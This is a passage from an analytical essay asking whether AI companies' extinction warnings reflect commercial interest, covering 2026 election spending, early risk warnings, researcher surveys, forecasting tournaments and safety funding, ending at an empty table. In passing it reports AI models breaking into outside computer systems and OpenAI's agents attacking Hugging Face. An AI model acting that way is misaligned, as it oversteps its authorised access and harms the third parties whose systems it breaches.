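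Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. In April, the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). By July, Citation Needed, a newsletter by the technology writer Molly White, had traced only $75.8 million to the network's three super PACs.

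Public First, its rival, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the head of the network, in February 2026, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic does not allow the nonprofit to spend Anthropic's donations on election work. This condition may matter less than it appears, because donations that cover the nonprofit's other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

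Meta concentrated its spending on the states. It put $65 million into four super PACs, then took back $25 million during the summer, according to a New York Times report described in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) found that in California, Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of the money given to outside groups that spent on legislative races. The companies say they are only speaking up for themselves, as any interest group does.

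AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to White's tracker. Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million of this in the primaries, and Stan reports that Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election. The tracker's July figures allow an estimate of each network's spending.

| Donor or network | Position on AI rules | Money in the 2026 elections |
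|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Roughly $35–40 million spent on congressional races |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | At least $21 million spent on congressional races |
| Meta's super PACs | Friendlier state laws on AI | $40 million from Meta after refunds |

The estimate for Leading the Future adds the $10 million for the general election to the $24.7 million it had spent by July. It also allows for up to $5 million more in late primaries, because Sledge's total leaves only that much for the two networks combined. The rest of the $79 million came from smaller groups, such as the conservative Alliance for a Better Future.

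The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Fortune counts $19 million in support because it includes other pro-safety groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and promised not to take cues from either company.

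The contest is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders want strict rules to protect their position. OpenAI had said that it supported the RAISE Act, yet its president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to the campaign against one of the legislators who wrote it. Brockman gave the money personally, so it is not proof of company policy. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups as well as in OpenAI, and their spending is what one would expect if they think regulation hurts both.

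If the donors hoped to choose the next Congress, they had little success. Sledge calculated a week before the election that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest sum spent on such a race, $4.8 million, supported the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First had mixed results. It spent $960,000 on a losing Republican in Alabama and $600,000 against a congressman in Colorado who lost his seat, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The money may have had more effect in state races. Wolffe (2026) reports in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* that at least nine Democrats backed by technology companies won seats in California's legislature.

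### Influence away from elections

The most important kinds of corporate influence may be harder to count than public positions and campaign donations. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what officials discuss, in 15 of the interviews. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9.

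The worry about weak or absent rules conflicts with Sacks's fear that companies will obtain heavy ones. The worry about neglected goals is closer to the distraction argument, because a company that sets the agenda could steer officials towards remote dangers. The seventeen interviews by Wei and colleagues can show how companies might influence policy, but not how often they succeed. The study was also finished before the election spending of 2026.

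In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies also act more subtly, using safety work itself, such as tests of their own models, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The White House accord fits this description because it builds on controls that companies run themselves. Regulators without their own experts are especially easy to steer in this way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that lawmakers who know little about AI turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have their own interests in the answer. It responds by warning against hasty regulation, whereas Wei and colleagues recommend that governments build up their own technical expertise.

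### Resistance, light rules or a bid for advantage?

Most of the industry has resisted binding rules, and this resistance explains more of the record than any plan to use regulation as protection from competitors. Google and Meta have opposed or declined to support nearly every American bill, although Google DeepMind's leaders warn of extinction and Meta's do not, so a company's warnings are a poor guide to its lobbying. OpenAI called for regulation in 2023 and fought the first strong bill a year later, which fits the critics' claim that it warned in order to look responsible. But Altman was already describing the danger to humanity in 2015, when no legislature was considering such a bill, so a wish to avoid regulation cannot explain why he began warning.

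Companies could also support light rules to prevent heavier ones. The best evidence for this is the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026, which Hashim thought weaker than its rival. But Anthropic opposed the federal block on state laws, which would have been a much easier way to prevent heavier rules. Amodei's November plan would also let the government stop a company from training a model, which goes well beyond what a company would offer just to avoid stricter laws.

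In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White says that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic would favour rules that match its existing practice whether it was motivated by commercial rivalry or sincere concern, so its support for SB 53 doesn't show which motive it has. Its position on SB 27, California's proposed cap on computing power for AI research, would be better evidence, because that bill would restrict work that Anthropic wants to do.

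## Do people without a commercial stake give the same warnings?

If AI companies' interests explain why people hear so much about extinction, such warnings should have been rare before the companies had anything to sell, and they should be rare today among people who gain nothing from them. The dates of the early warnings can help test the first prediction, and the opinions of researchers and forecasters outside the companies can help test the second. A company's lobbying can't test either, because the company already has interests to protect by the time it lobbies.

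### Warnings before the industry

In 1951, when the world had only a handful of computers, the mathematician Alan Turing said in a lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener of MIT described the problem more precisely in the journal Science in 1960. He wrote that a machine may act too fast for anyone to interrupt it, so its makers need to be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Good thought humans would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

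Turing had some connection with the computer business, since he wrote the programming manual for a machine sold by the engineering firm Ferranti, but the prospect of machines taking over was not what attracted buyers. Good was enthusiastic about building an ultraintelligent machine. His article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, and some AI executives now say something similar.

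By 2003, Bostrom had published his best-known example, a machine that turns the Earth into paper-clip factories because its goal is to make paper clips. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a short questionnaire that the two gave to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts expected superintelligence within 30 years of machines first matching people at most jobs, and put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result for humanity at about one in three. DeepMind existed at the time of the survey but had no product on sale.

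So the companies did not invent the warning, though they may have made it famous. Müller and Bostrom note that some people ignored these concerns or regarded them as science fiction. A critic can fairly ask what had changed by 2023, when heads of government began repeating them.

### Amodei in 2013, Altman in 2015

The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page record of a conversation dated 27 October 2013, in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others discuss strategy for dealing with superintelligence. Amodei was then a scientist with no job in the technology industry, and he co-founded Anthropic eight years later, in 2021. The early date makes it unlikely that he adopted the belief to sell a product, as does the fact that few customers would ever read the conversation.

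Alexander also quotes a July 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, described a safety team of two, himself and the researcher Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. Amodei hoped that organizations building AI could cooperate as more of them entered the field. That year he hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Greg Brockman kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" Brockman was one of the people most concerned with the business, and he apparently did not see talk of catastrophe as an obvious way to help it.

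Altman's early warning is weaker evidence. When he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, in February 2015, he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had no AI company. But in a follow-up post he asked governments both to regulate the technology and to fund groups that worked on it safely, and in May he proposed to Musk that Y Combinator start an AI laboratory so that Google would not develop the technology first. OpenAI opened in December. The gap between his warning and his interest is three months, compared with eight years for Amodei. The two men's views were also not independent, since Altman thanked Amodei in particular for reading drafts of the follow-up post.

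As OpenAI grew, Altman's tone softened. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that so far it was much less strange than one might expect. If he had been using fear to sell, his warnings would have grown stronger as he had more to sell. His later words fit a different commercial motive, reassuring customers and legislators, and they suggest that interests can weaken a warning as well as strengthen it. In September 2026 he welcomed Amodei's call to slow down, so the softening did not last.

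Once the companies existed, belief in the risk became hard to separate from self-interest. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to put humanity's benefit ahead of financial return, and in 2017 it received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk. Anthropic's first large investment, $124 million in 2021, came from a group led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on existential risk for years. Both companies recruited scientists who wanted to work on safety. Fear of AI helped them attract money and staff from the start, though many of the funders and employees shared that fear.

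This history also affected which of the people who believed in the risk became powerful. Someone who concluded in 2013 that nobody should build superintelligence did not start a company to build it. The people who now run the companies are those who thought that AI was very dangerous and that they should build it anyway. Amodei's 2013 conversation is good evidence that money did not lead him to think AI was dangerous, but it is not evidence about why he thought he should build it, which is the belief that has made him rich.

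### What researchers answer when somebody asks them

Executives and famous critics choose to speak, so their opinions may not be typical. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has tried to avoid this problem since 2016 by surveying people who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran its latest survey in 2024 and published it in September 2026. Alexander reports that the 1,580 respondents were mostly academics with no company affiliation. He says that over half gave at least a 10 percent chance to AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority.

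AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the method, which has changed little between surveys. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people, every author it could reach from six leading conferences and journals, and 15 percent took part. In the invitation, the group described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents received about $50. In 2024 the group contacted tens of thousands of people and received 1,580 replies, so the response rate was probably below 10 percent.

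Each respondent answered one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 47 percent of those who answered this version in 2023 gave at least 10 percent. The share was 51 percent for the version that asked only about cases in which humans were unable to control AI, and 41 percent for the version that added "within the next 100 years". The 2024 figure of more than half is therefore a small rise, or none.

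The earlier surveys directly test whether the companies created this worry. In 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. The median was still 5 percent in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and in October 2023, after the heads of the leading companies had signed the statement on extinction. Between the last two surveys, the share who gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. That share should have risen if executives' warnings had been shaping researchers' opinions.

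In 2023, 68 percent of these researchers thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 35 percent chose a slower one and 39 percent a faster one. More than half said that other people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Researchers may have become more worried since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, the two surveys put different questions to different people, so comparing them is a poor way to measure change.

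### Are the surveys biased?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. The objection about that assumption is fair for the question on extremely bad outcomes, but the three extinction questions don't require it, and respondents gave similar or higher estimates on those.

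Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it, because it never explained how AI would kill everyone. One version of the question did name a cause, loss of control. The median answer to that version was 10 percent, against 5 percent for extinction through AI of any kind. These medians are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is only one kind of extinction through AI and cannot be more likely than all kinds together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the inconsistency shows how rough the group's estimates were.

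The funding is another worry, because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for part of the work and both support efforts against AI risk. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in the FAQ that such funding has been easy to get, which leaves little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went to paying respondents so that people with little interest in the subject would also answer. The survey data provide a better defence, since only about one respondent in ten reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment as all respondents, 5 percent.

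*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was about 50 percent. AI Impacts' respondents evidently were not a group like that, but Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, points out that its sample leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics and fairness, whose authors might well have given lower figures.

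A University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to refute the claim that people without a commercial stake give the same warnings. The survey team invited 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. People answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 3 percent named existential risk, well behind malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs. Another 4 percent named the control of AI or its alignment with human values.

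The two results are compatible. Someone who thinks extinction has a 10 percent chance and a flood of misinformation a 90 percent chance may well name misinformation as the bigger worry. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking for probabilities hides uncertainty, and they have a point, since a person with no idea must still write down a number. But a question that allows only one answer leaves out every worry except the largest. A legislator can use the London survey to learn what researchers would have them work on first, but it is a poor guide to how many researchers think extinction is a real possibility.

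The London team's most useful evidence on the cause claim is its comparison of employers. If company interests caused fear of extinction, researchers employed by companies should fear it more than others do. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure was about the same in industry and in universities. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI and to name hype as their main worry. Only a few of these people can have worked for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the comparison covers industry in general and does not establish what people think inside the companies that give the warnings.

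### The forecasters who disagreed

Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included both specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. For months, participants made estimates alone, compared them in teams and tried to change each other's minds, with prizes for persuasive arguments. Superforecasters are about as disinterested as judges of AI can be, since their reputations depend on accuracy and most have no career in the field.

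| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 48% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 41–51% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | At least 10% | Over half |
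| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | |

The superforecasters' figure is about an eighth of the AI experts'. Both groups' estimates differ from those of AI Impacts' respondents partly because the tournament's question set a deadline and did not count disempowerment. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at about 2 percent, and the experts put it at 12 percent. Even 2 percent is a serious risk by the standards of most public policy.

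The tournament's experts were not a random sample either. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and AI risk is one of its main causes. The movement may attract people who have studied the danger, or it may teach people to see danger, and we can't tell which from the tournament.

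Later work by the same institute has not resolved the disagreement. In 2023 it brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical for eight weeks of reading and argument. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at around 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at around 0.1 percent. When the institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts in 2025, it found that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Accuracy on such questions was unrelated to how much forecasters feared extinction, so the superforecasters' large error on mathematics doesn't show that they are wrong about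 the risk by 2100.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, which has also been too cautious. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the panel's median forecast was a 20 percent chance that AI would substantially help solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. AI had done so by the end of 2026. The comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record a correction to the panel's report, which had given 23 percent as the probability of rapid AI progress. Panelists had in fact been asked what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid.

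Wording can matter far more than that. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, before estimating existential risk from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had not seen the odds. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant something tiny when they wrote 5 percent, since many others wrote 10 percent or more. That seems right, but we can't read much into the difference between 3 and 5 percent.

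### How independent are Hinton and Bengio?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks that underlies today's AI. Alexander relies heavily on Hinton and Bengio as experts whom no big company employs. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, fits that description, but Hinton has done so only since 2023, when he left Google, which had bought his start-up ten years earlier.

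Alexander quotes Hinton's estimate that AI has between a 10 and a 50 percent chance of destroying humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization. The three men were not answering the same question. Still, if selling AI had inflated Amodei's estimate, one would expect it to be noticeably higher than those of Hinton and Bengio, who don't sell AI. Amodei's range lies within Hinton's and includes Bengio's figure.

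Both scientists have other things to gain. They become more important if their invention might end the world, and their warnings have brought them both large audiences. Bengio now leads a nonprofit, founded in 2025, whose donors share his concern. But he changed his public position in 2023, before the nonprofit existed, and either scientist could have won admiration late in life by saying that AI would cure diseases.

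A more serious doubt is whether their warnings are independent. They have worked in the same small field for decades, and they changed their minds within months of each other after seeing what the same generation of language models could do. Their warnings are closer to one piece of evidence that two very able people examined than to two separate pieces. LeCun had the same training and saw the same models, and he isn't worried. He also has the largest commercial stake of the three prize-winners, since he runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion.

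The same caution applies to many of the other outsiders. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He left OpenAI in 2021, but he had been half of Amodei's safety team. Holden Karnofsky, who took part in the 2013 conversation with Amodei and read Altman's drafts in 2015, later ran Open Philanthropy, which funded OpenAI and AI Impacts. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have grown too close to the companies to restrain them. These ties matter even if nobody conspired, because people who have talked to one another for thirteen years will share some of their mistakes.

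Opinion is mixed among people further from the industry. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but reject the picture of it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. American national security leaders, who have their own reasons to want AI built, are more uneasy. In the survey reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent of them put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the highest level at which they would still press on to keep America's lead. They answered before the summer's incidents, in which AI models broke into outside computer systems.

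### Alexander and Karpf

Alexander thinks this evidence shows that every version of the corporate story is "clearly false". He argues that independent experts are as worried as company employees, that the executives held their views before they had companies, and that a plot to profit from such warnings would be stupid. He is right that companies didn't invent the danger, but Kayser-Bril's claim is that they made it prominent. A belief can be old, sincere and common among researchers and still make headlines because the companies with the largest press offices promote it. O'Donovan and colleagues suspect something like this when they contrast their 3 percent with the attention that the media and politicians give to extinction. However, journalists may need no encouragement, since the end of the world makes a better story than a biased hiring program.

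Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts most of the premises of Alexander's essay, which appeared five weeks later. Writing after Coxon resigned and Hubinger spoke up, he says the people giving the warnings "do believe what they are saying". But he objects that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and prides itself on clear thinking. Their friendships, careers and romances are tied to this community, and Karpf thinks they have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He calls them ideologues and compares Rationalism's place in Silicon Valley to Scientology's in Hollywood. The fact that some of them warned early or gave up salaries doesn't count against this view, because members of a sect are sincere and often make sacrifices.

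Alexander is among the best-known Rationalist writers, and Grace and colleagues thank him in their acknowledgements, so Karpf could also object to him as a source. The survey data are a better test of Karpf's theory that the belief came from the subculture, and they count against it. Researchers who could barely remember thinking about the subject gave the same median as the rest. Turing, Wiener and Good also wrote about the danger decades before there were any Rationalists. Karpf's theory explains the high and urgent estimates much better. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years is a far stronger claim than a 5 percent chance with no deadline, and that kind of confidence does seem concentrated among people who know each other.

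Karpf gives no reason in the essay for thinking superintelligence impossible or harmless. He calls it imaginary and fears instead that the rush to build it will make everything else worse. His is a debunking argument, which by Kahane's standard needs evidence that the community's beliefs would have been the same whatever the facts. The community has changed its estimates as AI improved, which is some evidence that its beliefs respond to the facts, although a sect can also interpret every event as confirmation.

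The researchers in Alexander's evidence who best answer Karpf do so because they had hardly thought about extinction, which also makes them poor authorities on whether it will happen. They have no commercial motive, so their answers are probably honest, but any warnings they give rest on weak evidence and should move a listener only a little.

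## What do advocates, governments and sceptics stand to gain?

People with no shares in an AI company can still gain from being believed about AI risk. Warnings of catastrophe bring grants to safety researchers and can bring new powers to governments, while reassurance protects chip makers' sales and investors' portfolios. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because of Anthropic's interests has the same reason to ask what these other speakers would lose if people stopped believing them.

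### Who pays for AI safety

The largest funder of AI safety work outside the companies is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the foundation has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include global health, animal welfare and AI safety. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to AI safety research, security and building up the field, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

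The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers, lists the other main sources. By its rough figures, Coefficient and these sources gave about $550 million in 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from Coefficient, and the total could reach about $1.8 billion in 2026. If these donors decided that the danger was small, many safety organizations would close. Coefficient says it is growing because powerful AI may arrive within a few years. It also says it expects a wave of new donors and wants the field to be ready for them, which would be a reason to grow whatever the size of the danger.

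*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how the field recruits people and forms its beliefs. It describes a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom, takes career advice from an online forum and ends up building language models at a technology company. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the field's career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. The people who produce the evidence of danger also recruit and train those who will later assess it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that by building an intellectual community separate from academia, safety researchers avoided its problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

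This is a good reason not to count the agreement of twenty safety nonprofits as twenty independent opinions. It is weaker evidence that only alarm gets funded. In 2023, Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on AI risk with two top prizes of $50,000 each. One went to an essay arguing that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, and the other to a rebuttal of a well-known argument for sudden loss of control. But it is easier to give a critic a prize than to fund a critic's career, and someone who thinks the whole subject is a mistake is unlikely to spend ten years working on it.

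### Policy staff in Washington

Safety funders also pay for expertise inside government. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarizes an October 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico found that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, each of whom had a funded fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled plans for AI licensing, also had a funded fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

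A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for such placements. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, says lawmakers need people who understand new technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reports that the institute trains fellows and helps them find posts for a year or two. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

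Stretton's objection is sound even if every fellow is honest, because a funder that chooses the experts influences which dangers lawmakers hear about. But the placements show only access. The critics Politico quoted feared that the fellows would steer Congress away from rules on present harms, and to show that this happened, someone would have to find a rule that an office dropped or weakened on a fellow's advice. Congress could remove the conflict of interest by paying for its own technical staff.

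### Small budgets and forgone salaries

Advocates reply that industry has far more money. Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Fifteen fellows at $150,000 a year would cost $2.25 million, about 3 percent of that sum, although the companies lobbied on many issues besides AI. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. That is about 45 times what all the safety funders together expected to give that year.

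These figures make it implausible that safety advocates dominate the debate by outspending everyone else, but they are weak evidence about any one person's incentives. A researcher paid from a grant cares about losing the job, however large Anthropic's budget is.

Advocates also reply that many of them could earn more by joining the companies. Coefficient encourages the organizations it funds to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent, which would hardly be necessary if warning about AI paid better than building it. This is a good answer for a machine-learning engineer who has turned down an offer from OpenAI. It doesn't apply to a campaigner or philosopher who never had such an offer and for whom a grant-funded job may be the best available, or to a safety researcher at Anthropic, who can work on the danger and also own shares in the company.

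### Donors with shares in AI companies

Some of the movement's money depends on the success of the companies it criticizes. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic and later moved their stake into a nonprofit. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put the stake's value at $500 million. By November 2026 it would have been worth billions, according to a New York Times article quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). A spokesman said the couple transferred the stake so that they would not profit personally, but declined to name the nonprofit. The movement also has personal ties to Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had hired Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

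Much larger sums may follow. Pollard reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the public offering price. Only part of this will go to AI safety, but a 2 percent fall in the share price would shrink the pledge by $2.2 billion, more than all the safety funders together expected to give in 2026. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Redwood depends on grants from Coefficient, whose chief executive expects AI wealth to sharply increase giving if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of the companies is coming to depend on their value.

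These shares create a different bias from the grants. An organization that depends on both does best if people think AI is dangerous enough to need a lot of safety research, but not so dangerous that governments should shut the companies down. Many people in the field hold roughly that view, and some campaigners for a halt complain that the big funders neglect them. Critics who say the safety movement profits from warning of doom have usually missed the possibility that its funding makes it too gentle with the companies.

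So far the money has not prevented criticism of Anthropic. In the statement that Matrice Jacobine reproduces, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the movement that helped create it.

### Governments and threat inflation

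Governments can gain from warnings because frightened people grant them powers they would otherwise refuse. Political scientists call it threat inflation when officials or other elites create more concern about a danger than a disinterested analysis would justify. In a 2004 study of the case for invading Iraq, Chaim Kaufmann argued that governments are good at this because they control secret intelligence and the public defers to them on security. The Cold War "missile gap" is another example.

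The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran explained in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) how such fears can spread. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind. A vivid story therefore makes the danger seem more likely, so more people talk about it, which makes examples even easier to recall. Some people join in because they assume so many others must know something. Others hide their doubts to avoid losing friends or votes. Kuran and Sunstein call those who deliberately set off this process "availability entrepreneurs". One of their cases is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 an environmental group took its report on the cancer risk to the television programme 60 Minutes, parents stopped buying apples, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar within months. Many scientists thought the group had greatly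 exaggerated the risk.

The warnings of September 2026 spread in a similar way, from one resignation to public agreement by colleagues and then to a bill in Congress. Advocates also pay to keep the subject in the news. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that the nonprofit is close to the AI safety movement. But a cascade can start from a true story as easily as from a false one, so the evidence that the first few people had matters more than how the story spread.

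AI warnings have been useful to officials. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, citing their military uses. A year later Jason Matheny, who heads the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the government, told staff that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a coming executive order, according to the Washington Examiner. Open Philanthropy had given RAND millions of dollars that year. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The power to block model releases, as in Amodei's November plan, would let officials stop a dangerous system, but they could also use it to reward companies that cooperate with them and punish those that don't.

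Most of these measures rest on the fear that a rival country will get powerful AI first. That fear suits a defence ministry, but the fear that nobody will be able to control the technology does not, because it implies limits on the ministry's own programmes. Ahmed thinks the two fears are connected. The page for the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* traces much of the safety field to American hostility to China and the fear that an authoritarian state will build a decisive AI system first. This account fits Amodei's argument for chip controls better than it fits Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that act too fast to interrupt.

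Governments also have reasons to play down the risk. They want investment in AI, and AI companies make up a growing share of the stock market. In February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month. If fear of losing control of AI were a convenient way for governments to gain power, officials would have had little reason to drop the subject so readily.

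### Executives who dismiss the risk

Unlike the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, most leaders of the largest technology firms have played down the danger of extinction or avoided the subject.

| Executive | What he said | Later position |
|---|---|---|
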